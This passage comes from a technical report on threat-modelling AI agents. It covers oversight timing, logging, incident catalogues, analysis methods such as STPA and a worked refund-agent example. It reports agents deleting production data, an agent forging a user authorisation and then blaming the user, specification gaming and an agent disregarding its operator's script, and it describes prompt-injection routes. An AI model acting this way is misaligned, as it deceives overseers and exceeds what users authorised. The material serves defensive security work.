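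Each remaining approval request should show the reviewer the action's exact target, its expected effect, whether anyone can undo it, and which part of the user's instructions supposedly permits it. "Run the migration script?" provides almost none of this, while "Delete three customer tables with no backup; you asked for a migration" makes it obvious that the action doesn't match what the user asked for.

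### Reversible and irreversible actions

An action's reversibility determines t_final, and therefore which kinds of oversight can work in time.

| Action | When the effect becomes final | Oversight that can work |
|---|---|---|
| Move an email to a 30-day bin | After 30 days | Weekly review of the log |
| Edit a file under version control | When someone runs or publishes the new version | Review before that point |
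| Send an email after a ten-minute delay | After ten minutes | Automatic alert and cancellation |
| Publish a password | At once, if anyone copies it | Approval beforehand |
| Delete a database with no backup | At once | Approval beforehand |

Companies can often lengthen t_final, the time before an action becomes irreversible, more easily than they can speed up their staff. A company that takes 15 hours to detect and stop an incident cannot prevent an immediate deletion, but it can reverse one that becomes permanent only after seven days. The delay helps only if somebody checks the deletions during that time and the agent's credentials do not allow it to empty the bin or delete the backups.

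Reversing an agent's action helps only if it also undoes the harm. *Shall We Approve?* includes tests of YoloFS, a system that shows the agent what each command changed and lets it reverse the change. On the tasks with damaged files, harm fell from 71.6% without approval to 35.3% with YoloFS. On a broader benchmark that included leaks, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 19.7% without approval. That difference could be chance, but it shows no sign of a benefit. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can take back a credential once an agent has sent it.

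Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most harms from agents were limited or easy to repair, because agents mainly work with code and data that people can restore. But one coding agent deleted a production system that held two and a half years of students' submissions. Another misread a request to clear a cache and erased an entire drive, including years of photographs, without asking for confirmation. Requiring approval for that one command would have been more useful than requiring it for every file edit before it.

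### Tying an action to an agent, a credential and a person

If oversight fails, investigators have to work out which agent acted, which credential it used and whose request it was carrying out. After the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that legal questions are shifting towards how organisations establish authority, attribution, accountability and evidence.

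The sales assistant, for example, uses one shared account for every employee. The database log shows this account deleted a record at 14:03, but 40 employees were using the assistant at the time. The company needs information from both the harness and the database to identify the run that deleted the record.

| Connection to establish | What the logs need |
|---|---|
| Action to agent | Run identifier, parent run, model and harness versions, exact tool call and result |
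| Agent to credential | The credential's identifier (not the secret itself), its issuer and its permissions at the time |
| Credential to person | The user who started the run, the request and any limits, and who or what approved the action |
| Harness log to service log | A request identifier that both systems record, with synchronised clocks |

The shared request identifier also helps reveal actions that bypassed the harness. If an agent finds the database token in a file and uses it directly, the database records a request with no match in the harness log. The company may not know which run made that request, but it knows something used the credential outside the approved route.

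The log has to record where each message came from, because the agent's account may be wrong. In one case listed by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, Claude wrote a message authorising itself to deploy a website, deployed it, and then claimed that the user had written the message. If the harness labels each message with its source when it arrives, investigators can check who wrote it. The agent must not have permission to change those labels or delete the log.

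METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against users' intentions. In five, the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer review, but in none did it effectively disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs. This is encouraging for companies that keep and read logs, although an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in such a catalogue.

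Many companies lack basic records of their agents. In a ServiceNow poll reported in ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*, 53% of security teams had a full and accurate record of their agents in production, and 24% had found agents that nobody had registered. Cequence Security reports that companies had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and that many left working credentials behind. An investigator who traces an action to such a credential may still find no one responsible for it.

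Fuller logs can expose personal or confidential information contained in prompts and tool results. In the Trellix survey, privacy, legal and compliance limits were the most common barrier to detecting insider incidents, named by 46% of respondents. A company can keep identifiers and permissions for a long time but restrict access to the full text and delete it sooner.

### What outsiders can learn afterwards

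People outside the company usually can't see these logs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that existing reporting processes don't provide enough of the information needed to understand agent incidents, such as the user's prompts. Researchers have tried to find the missing information in public material.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts about AI misbehaviour that included an image or a link to a conversation. They collected 3.39 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A language model screened these down to 183,420, which Claude Opus 4.6 then scored for evidence of scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want) or related behaviour. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored at least five out of nine.

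About three-quarters of the incidents (516) had the minimum score, only one scored eight and none scored nine. "Related behaviour" includes disobeying a user without hiding it, and some cases involve false statements but no unauthorised action. The sample covers only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to publish on one website. Screenshots can be fake, although the scoring instructions were meant to exclude implausible ones. On a test set of 52 posts, the model agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other.

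The 183,420 figure counts posts that passed a loose filter, not uses of an agent, so dividing the 698 incidents by it does not give a rate of misbehaviour. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first and last months, while posts that passed the filter rose 1.7-fold. This could mean that agents misbehaved more often, that more people used them, or that users posted better evidence.

Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, keeps a ledger of public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that, as of 30 October, the ledger held 59 incidents dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of cases and the exact model and version in 12%.

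The ledger includes only incidents that became public, so the median delay of 70 days covers only those that were eventually disclosed. The typical delay is probably longer, because the data does not yet include recent incidents that companies will disclose later. For a threat model, the missing causes are a bigger problem than the missing incidents. An engineer who reads that an agent deleted a database, but not which credential it held or whether anyone approved the command, cannot tell whether their own system has the same condition.

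A coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, has proposed a framework for reporting incidents involving AI agents. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), participating companies would have to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records of what went wrong. Companies that don't join would have no such duty, and participants could report only the incidents they detect.

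## Methods for mapping the conditions

Public accounts of incidents rarely name the condition that failed, so engineers have to look for open routes to unauthorised action in their own systems. Some methods list the threats to each part of a system, while others trace authority, information or control through the whole system. The coding agent with the leftover token is a useful test for all these methods. Its user asked it only to read, but its token also permits writing, so an unwanted push to the repository would succeed even with no attacker and every part working as designed.

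### Diagrams and STRIDE

Traditionally, an engineer first draws a data-flow diagram. For the coding agent, the diagram has boxes for the user, the harness, the project's files and the code-hosting service, arrows for the data passing between them, and lines for the trust boundaries. The engineer then checks each box and arrow for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed STRIDE at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article from the security consultancy Bishop Fox.

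| Kind of threat | A question about the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could someone else use the agent's token? |
| Tampering | Could an outsider alter a file that the agent reads? |
| Repudiation | Could a user deny having started a run? |
| Information disclosure | Could private code reach an outsider? |
| Denial of service | Could a flood of tool calls bring the service down? |
| Elevation of privilege | Could a user get the agent to do something that the user may not do? |

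With six questions for each part, a diagram with four boxes and six arrows gives up to 60 questions (10 × 6), though some don't apply to every part. The output is a list of threats.

None of these questions leads directly to the leftover token. An engineer who had already thought of the push could record it as tampering, because it changes data without permission. But a data-flow diagram normally shows A_exec(s), the actions open to the agent, without showing A_auth(s), the actions the user has authorised. The engineer can write the authorised operations beside each arrow.

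Agents are also hard to place in the diagram. Bishop Fox points out that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, and that one process may trust it as an insider while another should treat it as a possibly hostile outsider. The article recommends using STRIDE with a newer framework made for agents, and treating agents as potential insider threats. Treating them this way helps with the leftover token, because an insider already has valid access.

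### Catalogues written for agents

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced the newer framework, MAESTRO, through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. An engineer using it divides the system into layers, such as the model, its data, the agent software and the infrastructure, then looks for threats within and across them. For example, an instruction planted in the data might change the model's plan and cause harm through a token stored in the infrastructure. Three teams that each reviewed one layer could miss this route. *MAESTRO*, a reference guide to the framework, presents the layers as a complement to an existing list of agent threats from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

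*Securing Agentic AI* (2025), by Narajala and Narayan of Amazon Web Services, presents the Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents (ATFAA), which gives engineers nine threats to check. One is memory poisoning, in which false or malicious content enters an agent's memory and grows more influential each time the agent retrieves it. Narajala and Narayan pair the threats with six defensive strategies, called SHIELD, and acknowledge their drawbacks. For instance, monitoring can slow the system down, and frequent re-authentication can frustrate users.

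*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a review of such frameworks, rates ATFAA's mitigations as strongest for threats to infrastructure and trust boundaries. It finds the coverage weakest for behaviour that arises inside the model, user-side web security, interface design and the effects of combining several agent frameworks. The weak coverage of model behaviour matters for the coding agent because the unwanted push may start simply with the model misreading its task.

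OWASP's agentic Top 10 is a shorter checklist. Its entries include supply-chain vulnerabilities, such as a compromised plug-in, and "rogue agents", which pursue misaligned goals without an attacker's involvement. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* gives the example of a rogue agent that deletes backups to reduce costs.

Engineers have to apply most of these catalogues by hand. *ATAG* (2025) criticises ATFAA for this and proposes a semi-automated alternative based on attack graphs. An attack graph links each step an attacker could take to the steps it makes possible, much like the calculation of what tools can do in combination. Software can redraw the graph when the system changes, but the graph still starts from an attacker.

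### Why a list of attacks can overlook valid access

An attacker usually starts without access, so a list of attacks focuses on ways to gain it. The coding agent already has a valid token and can push the change without stealing a credential, deceiving anyone or exploiting a flaw. A team could therefore block every attack on its list and still not prevent the push.

None of the violations in the FORGE-BENCH experiments involved an attacker. A threat model that listed only attacks would have missed every route the agents used, except any that an attack would also have needed.

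OWASP's entry on rogue agents partly fills the gap, but it focuses on the agent's goals. An agent that pushes a fix because it misunderstood the request has no misaligned goal in the ordinary sense. A team with a well-behaved model might therefore decide that the entry doesn't apply and never check the token that lets the agent push.

Engineers can find such cases by going through the agent's permissions as well as the list of attacks. For each permission, they can ask what would happen if the agent used it during a task that didn't call for it. This takes longer than checking ten entries, but it covers the token's write permission even if no one has imagined a reason for the agent to use it.

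### Judging a call against two graphs

Surapani and colleagues recommend a delegation graph, which traces authority, and a provenance graph, which traces information. An engineer can build both without assuming an attacker. The delegation graph requires a list of the principals and what each one delegated. The provenance graph requires a list of every source of text and every place the agent can send data.

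When the agent proposes a tool call, the check uses the delegation graph to determine whether the authority passed down to the agent covers the operation, and the provenance graph to determine whether the content that prompted the call is allowed to do so. The call should go ahead only if it passes both tests.

Suppose the coding agent's user asks it to find the cause of a crash and says it may read the project and its public documentation but change nothing.

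| Proposed call | Does the delegated authority cover it? | What prompted it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a source file | Yes | The user's request | Allow |
| Push a fix | No | The agent's plan for the user's request | Refuse |
| Open a documentation page that contains a form, and submit it | No | Text on the page | Refuse |
| Read the project's deployment notes | Yes | A stranger's comment on the bug report | Ask the user |

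The push fails because the user delegated only reading. If the engineer had drawn the delegation graph from the token's permissions instead of the user's request, the push would have passed. The method therefore depends on someone recording the user's limits in a form that software can check.

Provenance is harder to establish, because the harness can't trace a call to the sentence in the model's context that led to it. If the harness treats all the text as a source, almost every call counts as influenced by outsiders once the agent has read one public comment. Designs such as CaMeL avoid this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the steps.

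A sub-agent that receives authority from two agents can sometimes do things that neither could do alone. If one agent lends it access to private code and the other lends it a publishing tool, the sub-agent can publish the private code. Checking each call against the authority granted for that particular task, rather than everything the sub-agent holds, would prevent this.

These graphs can justify a decision about one call, but they don't track totals across many calls unless someone adds a running count. They also don't show how quickly people respond when a call goes wrong.

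### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in industries such as aviation, rail and defence. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety constraints, which can happen even when no component breaks. The analysis includes the people who set permissions and respond to alerts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to AI and describes four steps.

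The analyst begins by listing losses (outcomes that stakeholders want to prevent) and the hazards that could lead to them. For the coding agent, a loss might be a faulty release reaching customers. The hazard is a repository containing a change nobody authorised, and inverting it gives the constraint that the repository must contain only authorised changes.

The next step is to draw the control structure. A controller gives commands, called control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. A platform team issues the agent's token, the user instructs and stops the agent, and the agent changes the repository. The agent is therefore both a controller and a controlled process.

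The analyst then considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. The table shows these for the platform team's decision to grant write access.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The agent can't deliver a fix the user requested, so the user lends it a more powerful login |
| Someone takes it when it causes a hazard | The agent gets write access for a task that only requires reading |
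| Someone takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent gets write access before anyone has approved its plan |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The token still works after the job that needed it |

The leftover token is in the last row, so an analyst who follows the steps will find it without having to think of an attack first. The first row is useful because it identifies a restriction that could lead someone to grant wider access.

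In the last step, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might occur. For example, the platform team may fail to revoke a token because it wrongly believes that tokens expire automatically, because it receives no report of which tokens are still active, or because it knows about the token but needs a week to get permission to revoke it. Each cause has a different fix, and a data-flow diagram would probably show none of these causes.

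Barrett and colleagues use the method to build a table of ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. They treat granting access as a control action, alongside deploying the system and keeping it running. This makes the decision to give an agent a permission part of the safety analysis.

Barrett and colleagues' table has two entries for granting access, and both trace the hazard to a mistaken process model, meaning the controller's beliefs about how the system works. In one, the AI system has found its own way to meet a safety constraint and chooses not to comply with an instruction. In the other, it concludes that compliance would breach the constraint. These entries cover only an AI system that knowingly disobeys. The four kinds of unsafe action already cover more ordinary problems, such as a token that lasts too long. Barrett and colleagues describe the table as preliminary,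 so an engineer should use it to prompt ideas, not as a complete list.

Barrett and colleagues also try the table on an imagined intelligence agency that uses an agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages. Staff can update the monitoring terms, but testing and approval may delay the update while suspects adopt new language. An inventory of the agent's tools and permissions would not reveal this hazard. They found STPA straightforward to apply, but they invented the case and did not compare STPA with other methods. They also leave out interactions between agents, which contributed to the breach of Hugging Face.

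The four possibilities fit events in that breach, though the fit is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI did not stop the run after the alert of 27 June, so nobody took the control action when it was needed. It later suspended its hacking tests but resumed them while the package store still had a route to the internet, so the suspension was too short.

### Missing responsibilities and gradual drift

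STPA starts from a diagram of the control structure, and that diagram may be wrong. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines STPA with two related methods. It applies all three to one case, a coding agent inside a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents.

In System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), the analyst extracts each responsibility from written policies and checks that it has an owner, a means of acting and a source of feedback. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies this way. Public documents named a controller that could expand a deployment but none that could contract it. They also described controls such as sandboxes and lists of permitted commands without saying who keeps the underlying rules up to date. These findings show what outsiders can't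 verify, since a company may have assigned the duties privately.

In their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues considered why an order to stop an agent might arrive after the harm has occurred. They identified slow internal procedures and delayed feedback as possible causes. In either case, the stop control itself would pass a test.

In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the analyst divides everyday work into functions, records what each one needs and produces, and asks what happens when several vary within their normal range at the same time. For the coding agent, the functions include writing the code, reviewing it and monitoring the agent.

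Carlucci and colleagues describe four ways the controls might weaken without anything failing. Exceptions to the rules can accumulate while reviewers face more code. A new model can arrive before anyone has adjusted the monitoring to it. Reviewers can gradually come to judge the agent's work against code it wrote earlier. And a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside the code may check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently.

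Small changes can matter when they affect every control. Suppose an unauthorised change has to get past three independent checks, each of which misses 10% of such changes. All three miss 0.1% of them (0.1³). If productivity pressure raises each miss rate to 20%, all three miss 0.8% (0.2³), so eight times as many unauthorised changes get through.

FRAM works best when the analyst can watch people work, which Carlucci and colleagues could not do. It also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is poorly suited to analysing an agent that deliberately evades its controls.

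### Deriving limits from benchmark errors

A team can also start from a model's mistakes. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026) propose this in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, for defence and intelligence agencies that want to know which affordances and permissions to restrict first. Their proposal builds on the framework from Stix and colleagues and has three stages.

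1. The agency tests the model on questions that resemble its intended work.
2. For each statistically significant wrong answer, it lists the access the model would need to carry that answer out.
3. It removes the access that wrong answers need and the right answer does not.

If P_wrong is the set of affordances and permissions behind the wrong answers and P_right is the set that the right answer needs, the agency removes

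P_wrong − P_right.

In one example, an intelligence agency's assistant has 11 pages of handwritten notes from a Top Secret briefing, and some lines have no classification marking. An analyst cleared only for Secret material asks for a summary. The assistant should leave the unmarked lines out, propose a marking for each, and send the proposals to a human classifier. It would be wrong to label all the unmarked lines Top Secret or Unclassified, or to use them in the summary without a label.

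Pistillo and colleagues list four affordances and ten permissions that the wrong answers might require. The right answer doesn't need two of these permissions: editing the notes to add markings, and using unmarked lines in a summary. Removing both permissions blocks all three wrong answers while leaving the right one possible.

Removing the second permission may be difficult in practice. If the model reads the whole document, its harness can't reliably detect whether a sentence in the summary draws on an unmarked line. The agency would have to remove those lines before the summarising model receives the text, and use a separate process to propose the markings. Pistillo and colleagues assume that effective enforcement exists.

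This approach does not require assuming an attacker. It would find the coding agent's write permission if one of the questions described a read-only task and the model answered by pushing a fix. It misses any situation the questions leave out. It also does nothing when P_wrong − P_right is empty, as it may be for an assistant that needs the same permission to archive the right email and the wrong one.

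A good score is weak grounds for leaving access open. A model that makes no mistakes on 100 independent questions could still have a true error rate of about 3% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks can be unrealistic or incomplete, and that models may recognise when they are being tested. They illustrate the method with a single question and report no results from any model, so it is still an untested proposal.

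### What the government agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK have published joint guidance on agentic AI. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They divide the risks into five groups and illustrate each with a scenario.

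| Risk group | Condition in the agencies' scenario |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent has broad access that the organisation reviewed only at deployment |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on old authorisation decisions and can reach neighbouring agents |
| Behaviour | An update agent can delete firewall logs, even at the request of someone outside the IT group |
| Structure | Agents pass on unclear tasks and accept each other's false outputs |
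| Accountability | Several agents share a decision and their logs are fragmented |

A malicious person causes the harm in the first three scenarios, while in the last two it begins with a flaw or error inside the system. The agencies also discuss specification gaming, such as when an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates. The guidance therefore covers agents that misuse valid access, although its examples focus more on attackers.

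For threat modelling, the agencies recommend up-to-date catalogues of threats to AI systems, including OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS. They warn that existing catalogues may miss attacks specific to agents and that analysing components separately is insufficient. They also recommend STPA, its security extension STPA-Sec, and CAST, a related method for investigating incidents.

This advice is sensible but very broad. The agencies list well over a hundred practices without ranking them, so a small company would still need to decide what to do first. They also offer no evidence that organisations which follow these practices have fewer incidents. Limiting agents to low-risk tasks is of little help to organisations that already use them on sensitive systems.

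### Choosing a method

The methods differ mainly in what the engineer needs to start with, which also determines what they are likely to miss.

| Method | Starting material | Output | Assumed attacker? | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Data-flow diagram | Threats to each part | Usually | Misuse of valid access |
| MAESTRO, ATFAA, OWASP lists | Layers or known threats | Threats that apply to the system | Mostly | Problems outside the catalogue |
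| Two graphs | Delegations and sources of information | A decision on each call | No | Totals across calls, slow responses |
| STPA | Losses and control structure | Unsafe control actions and their causes | No | Losses or controllers that nobody listed |
| STECA | Written policies | Missing responsibilities | No | What people do in practice |
| FRAM | Account of everyday work | Ways that controls can weaken | No | Deliberate evasion |
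| Benchmark errors | Test questions and answers | Access to remove | No | Situations outside the test |

For a single agent with a few tools, the best start is probably to go through the permissions and apply the four STPA questions to each grant of access. This is quick, and it finds the leftover token. An agent that reads outside text also needs a catalogue of attacks, because an engineer is unlikely to think of every kind of injection alone. A company with many agents and teams has more reason to use the full set of systems methods. Carlucci and colleagues suggest doing STECA first, then STPA and FRAM, so that each can use the results of the one before, but they ran the three in parallel and have not tested this order.

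### Whether the methods find real faults

The most concrete evidence for STPA comes from outside AI agents. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They reported defects and said that finding them at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging for a modest amount of work, but the judgement came from people who already knew about the incidents, and Mylius mentions no second team that spent the same time on another method.

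The four studies of AI systems provide less evidence, and none shows that its method finds real faults in a deployed agent. Mylius concludes from a scenario in an earlier paper, not a working system, that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Carlucci and colleagues state that they have not confirmed that the hazards they identify occur in practice. Barrett and colleagues tried their table on an imagined case, and Pistillo and colleagues illustrated theirs with an invented question.

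Another uncertainty is how much the result depends on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and warn that this can skew which ones an analyst considers.

A company can estimate how much it is missing by asking two teams to analyse the same system separately. Suppose one finds 12 faults and the other 10, with six in common. If the teams work independently and every fault is equally easy to find, the estimated total is

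12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the two teams have found 16 faults, so about four remain. The real number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious faults. A stricter test would plant known faults, such as a token with too many permissions, in a copy of the system and count how many each method finds.

### When the map goes out of date

A map of the conditions goes out of date as agents gain tools, services change their rules, and suppliers replace models. If a company makes two relevant changes a week and reviews its threat model every 13 weeks, up to 26 changes can accumulate between reviews, and each goes unreviewed for six and a half weeks on average.

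In February 2026, Leath and Huang wrote in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that developers were already putting agents into production without threat models. They propose making MAESTRO part of the automated pipeline that checks and releases software. *ATAG* also proposes continuous assessment, through a company's existing security tools. Either approach could shorten the wait for an assessment from weeks to minutes, but only for changes that the software can detect, and a supplier can alter a model or an outside service without touching the company's code.

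The company therefore needs to run tests such as the trial push on a schedule, not only after its own changes. It can write each limit as a statement that software can check, such as "this agent's token cannot push to the repository". A failed test shows that the limit no longer holds, even if nobody knows what changed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents throughout development and with different tools, models and levels of access. Varying the tests in this way would also reveal limits that hold only for the current set-up.

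Some limits depend on people and can't be tested by attempting a prohibited action. For these, Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking figures over time, including how much agent activity is monitored, how long people take to act on an alert, how much code each reviewer has to check, and the number and age of exceptions to the permissions. An engineer who checked the exceptions would notice a token that still existed after its job had ended, provided somebody had recorded it as an exception. Detailed figures could help an attacker, so Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries and giving the rest to an auditor in confidence.

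Repeated testing covers only the limits that somebody has already written down. If a colleague connects a tool that can publish code by another route, a test that the agent's access token cannot publish code will still pass. The engineer has to redraw the map whenever a tool, permission or model is known to have changed, and run the tests in between to catch changes that nobody announced.

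## A worked threat model of a customer-refund agent

In this invented example, a shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints about online orders. For each ticket, the agent may read the ticket and that customer's record, refund up to $50 in total on the order concerned, and reply to the customer. One customer paid $500 for a set of pans, and a lid worth $30 arrived cracked.

The map combines several of the methods described above. It starts from the agent's permissions, represents each unauthorised effect as a rule with preconditions that must all hold, and traces customer data everywhere it could go.

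### What the agent may do and what it can do

The developers connected the agent to four tools, which read records, issue refunds, send email and fetch web pages. They gave it one service account for all tickets because that was the quickest way to get it working.

| Operation | Authorised for this ticket | Executable with the agent's credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Read records | This ticket and this customer's record | Every customer's record |
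| Issue refunds | Up to $50 in total on this order | Any sum on any order |
| Send email | Replies to this customer | Email to anyone |
| Fetch web pages | Nobody authorised it | Any page |

Real companies have similar gaps. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner's account from finance, describes an agent that helped check new customers' identities. Its tools had broad service-account permissions because the company's access system could not tie a credential to one agent's task. Stripe, a payment company, warns that anyone with an account's secret key can issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts.

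Subtracting the authorised column from the executable one gives four effects that the shop wants to prevent:

- a refund above $50 on the ticket's order
- a refund on another order
- reading another customer's record
- sending customer data to anyone except the ticket's customer

Fetching an irrelevant web page is also unauthorised, but the shop accepts that risk. The web tool still matters because customer data could leak through it.

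### The conditions behind each effect

Each route to an effect is a set of conditions that must all hold.

| Effect | Conditions that must all hold | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| Refund above $50 | The agent has the refund tool; its token covers this order; the payment system accepts a total above $50 | 1 |
| Refund on another order | The agent has the refund tool; it can name another order; its token covers that order | 1 |
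| Reading another record | The agent has the record tool; it can name another customer; its token opens that record | 1 |
| Sending data outside | The agent has customer data in its context; a tool can carry the data out; the agent chooses the destination | 4 |

The last effect has four routes because this customer's data or other customers' data can leave either by email or in a web address. The two routes for other customers' data also require every condition for reading another customer's record.

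Let H be the set of conditions that currently hold, and let R_1, …, R_k be the routes to an effect. The agent can produce the effect if

R_i ⊆ H for at least one i.

The shop can block a route by removing any one of its conditions, but it prevents the effect only if it blocks every route. If it removed the email tool, for example, the agent could still send data out through the web.

Some conditions are impractical to remove. The shop could try to hide other order numbers from the agent, but if the numbers run in sequence, the agent can guess one. The shop also cannot keep this customer's data out of the agent's context, because the agent needs it to answer the ticket.

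### Three causes for the same set of conditions

An injected instruction, a misread request and an overeager attempt to help could each lead to any of the four effects.

| Effect | Injected instruction | Misread request | Overeager help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund above $50 | Text in the ticket tells the agent to refund the whole order | The agent takes "refund the lid" to mean the full set | The agent decides that the customer deserves all $500 back |
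| Refund on another order | The text names a different order | The customer mentions an earlier order as a comparison | The agent finds an earlier faulty purchase and refunds that too |
| Reading another record | The text asks for details of other buyers | The agent opens the record of someone with the same name | The agent looks up how the shop treated similar complaints |
| Sending data outside | The text asks for a copy of the record at a new address | The agent takes "tell the courier" as permission to forward the record | The agent sends the customer's details to the manufacturer to speed up a replacement |

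The conditions are the same across each row. In the first row, the payment system receives a request for $500 on the same order in all three cases, so a $50 cap stops all three. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* uses similar reasoning, citing both invented actions and prompt injection as grounds for treating the model as untrusted. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells the policy service that the post describes.

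*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for testing agents, lists disclosing another customer's data and acting on another customer's orders among its customer-service risks. Both risks involve an attacker who tricks or instructs the agent, but the shop needs the same restrictions even if every customer is honest.

The causes still affect how often each effect occurs, and they are hard to predict from a few runs. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a reply from a support agent that was told to follow a script for retaining customers. The agent judged the script manipulative and skipped it to help the customer, but it passed an $899 refund to the billing team because its authority stopped at $500. Since the agent had disregarded another of its operator's instructions, its restraint over the refund is weak evidence that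 it would always keep to the limit.

### Ranking the changes by the routes they close

The table compares five changes, each made alone to the original set-up.

| Change | Refund above $50 | Refund on another order | Reading another record | Sending data outside | Routes closed (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the limits in the prompt | Open | Open | Open | Open | 0 |
| Limit the token to this ticket's order and customer | Open | Closed | Closed | This customer's data only | 4 |
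| Cap total refunds at $50 per order in the payment system | Closed | Up to $50 per order | Open | Open | 1 |
| Fix the recipient of every email as this customer | Open | Open | Open | Web only | 2 |
| Remove free web access | Open | Open | Open | Email only | 2 |

Stating the limits in the prompt is worthwhile because it may make violations less frequent, but it closes no routes. The narrower token, which applies least privilege to each ticket, closes the most routes and limits a possible leak to one customer's data instead of every customer's. Together, the last four changes close all seven routes.

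The four changes' individual counts add up to nine because two routes are each closed by two changes. Other customers' data cannot leave by email if the token blocks access to their records or if the recipient is fixed, and a similar pair of barriers closes the web route. This overlap helps if one barrier fails. Once the narrower token is in place, each of the other three changes closes one more route.

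The count is a good first ranking, but it doesn't reflect how much harm each route could do or how hard each change is to make. The cap closes only one route, but that route could cost the shop $450 more than it authorised on this order alone. Fixing the email recipient may take a developer an afternoon, while the token may require a new service. The shop could therefore make the quick changes first, as long as it doesn't leave the token until last just because it is harder.

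The shop needs more than the payment company's standard settings for the token and the cap. A business can set Stripe's restricted keys to Read, Write or None for each type of resource, but a key with permission to write refunds is not limited to one order. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains that multiple refunds on one charge cannot total more than the original payment, which in the example is $500, not $50.

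The shop can put a small refund service between the agent and Stripe. The service keeps the Stripe key and accepts a token that names the ticket, order and customer. It checks the request against the token, adds the amount to earlier refunds on the order, and refuses any total above $50. The agent must have no access to the Stripe key, or it could bypass the service.

The service can refuse an unauthorised action without recognising it as an attack. Surapani and colleagues trace an example in which a calendar invitation asks an assistant to send out its user's salary information. The check refuses because the salary system is outside the task and the request came from untrusted text.

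These restrictions also block some useful actions. Without web access, the agent can't open a courier's page to track a parcel. The shop can replace the web tool with one that takes the order's tracking number and contacts only that courier. A customer who deserves the full $500 has to wait for an employee. Stripe's *API keys* describes how to tag a key as belonging to an autonomous agent, which automatically subjects it to approval rules.

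### Adding oversight

Before the shop makes these changes, its main protection is an employee who checks the refund log. Suppose the agent starts issuing 20 wrongful refunds of $500 an hour, just after a check. If r is the number of refunds per hour, a the amount of each and T the hours until the next check, the loss before discovery is

L = r × a × T.

| Size of each wrongful refund | Daily check | Hourly check |
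|---|---|---|
| $500 | $240,000 | $10,000 |
| $50, with the cap | $24,000 | $1,000 |

These losses are worst cases, and the average is half as large if the problem is equally likely to start at any time between checks. But the timing test also includes the time needed to decide to stop the agent and then stop it. If that takes an hour, another 20 refunds go out, so the worst-case loss from $500 refunds is $250,000 with a daily check and $20,000 with an hourly one.

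The shop probably cannot recover most of the money by cancelling refunds after discovery, because Stripe allows only some card refunds to be cancelled, and only for a short period. The refund service could instead hold each refund for two hours before sending it to Stripe. If the shop checks refunds every hour and takes less than an hour to stop the agent, an employee could then cancel every wrongful refund the check identified. Customers would hardly notice the delay, because a refund already takes about 5–10 business days to appear on their statement.

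The cap makes each wrongful refund smaller but also harder to find. A search for refunds above $50 would catch the $500 refunds but not the $50 ones. To find those, an employee would have to compare a sample of refunds with their tickets, which takes much longer than searching by amount. At 20 wrongful refunds an hour, a problem that nobody noticed for a week would cost $168,000 even with the cap.

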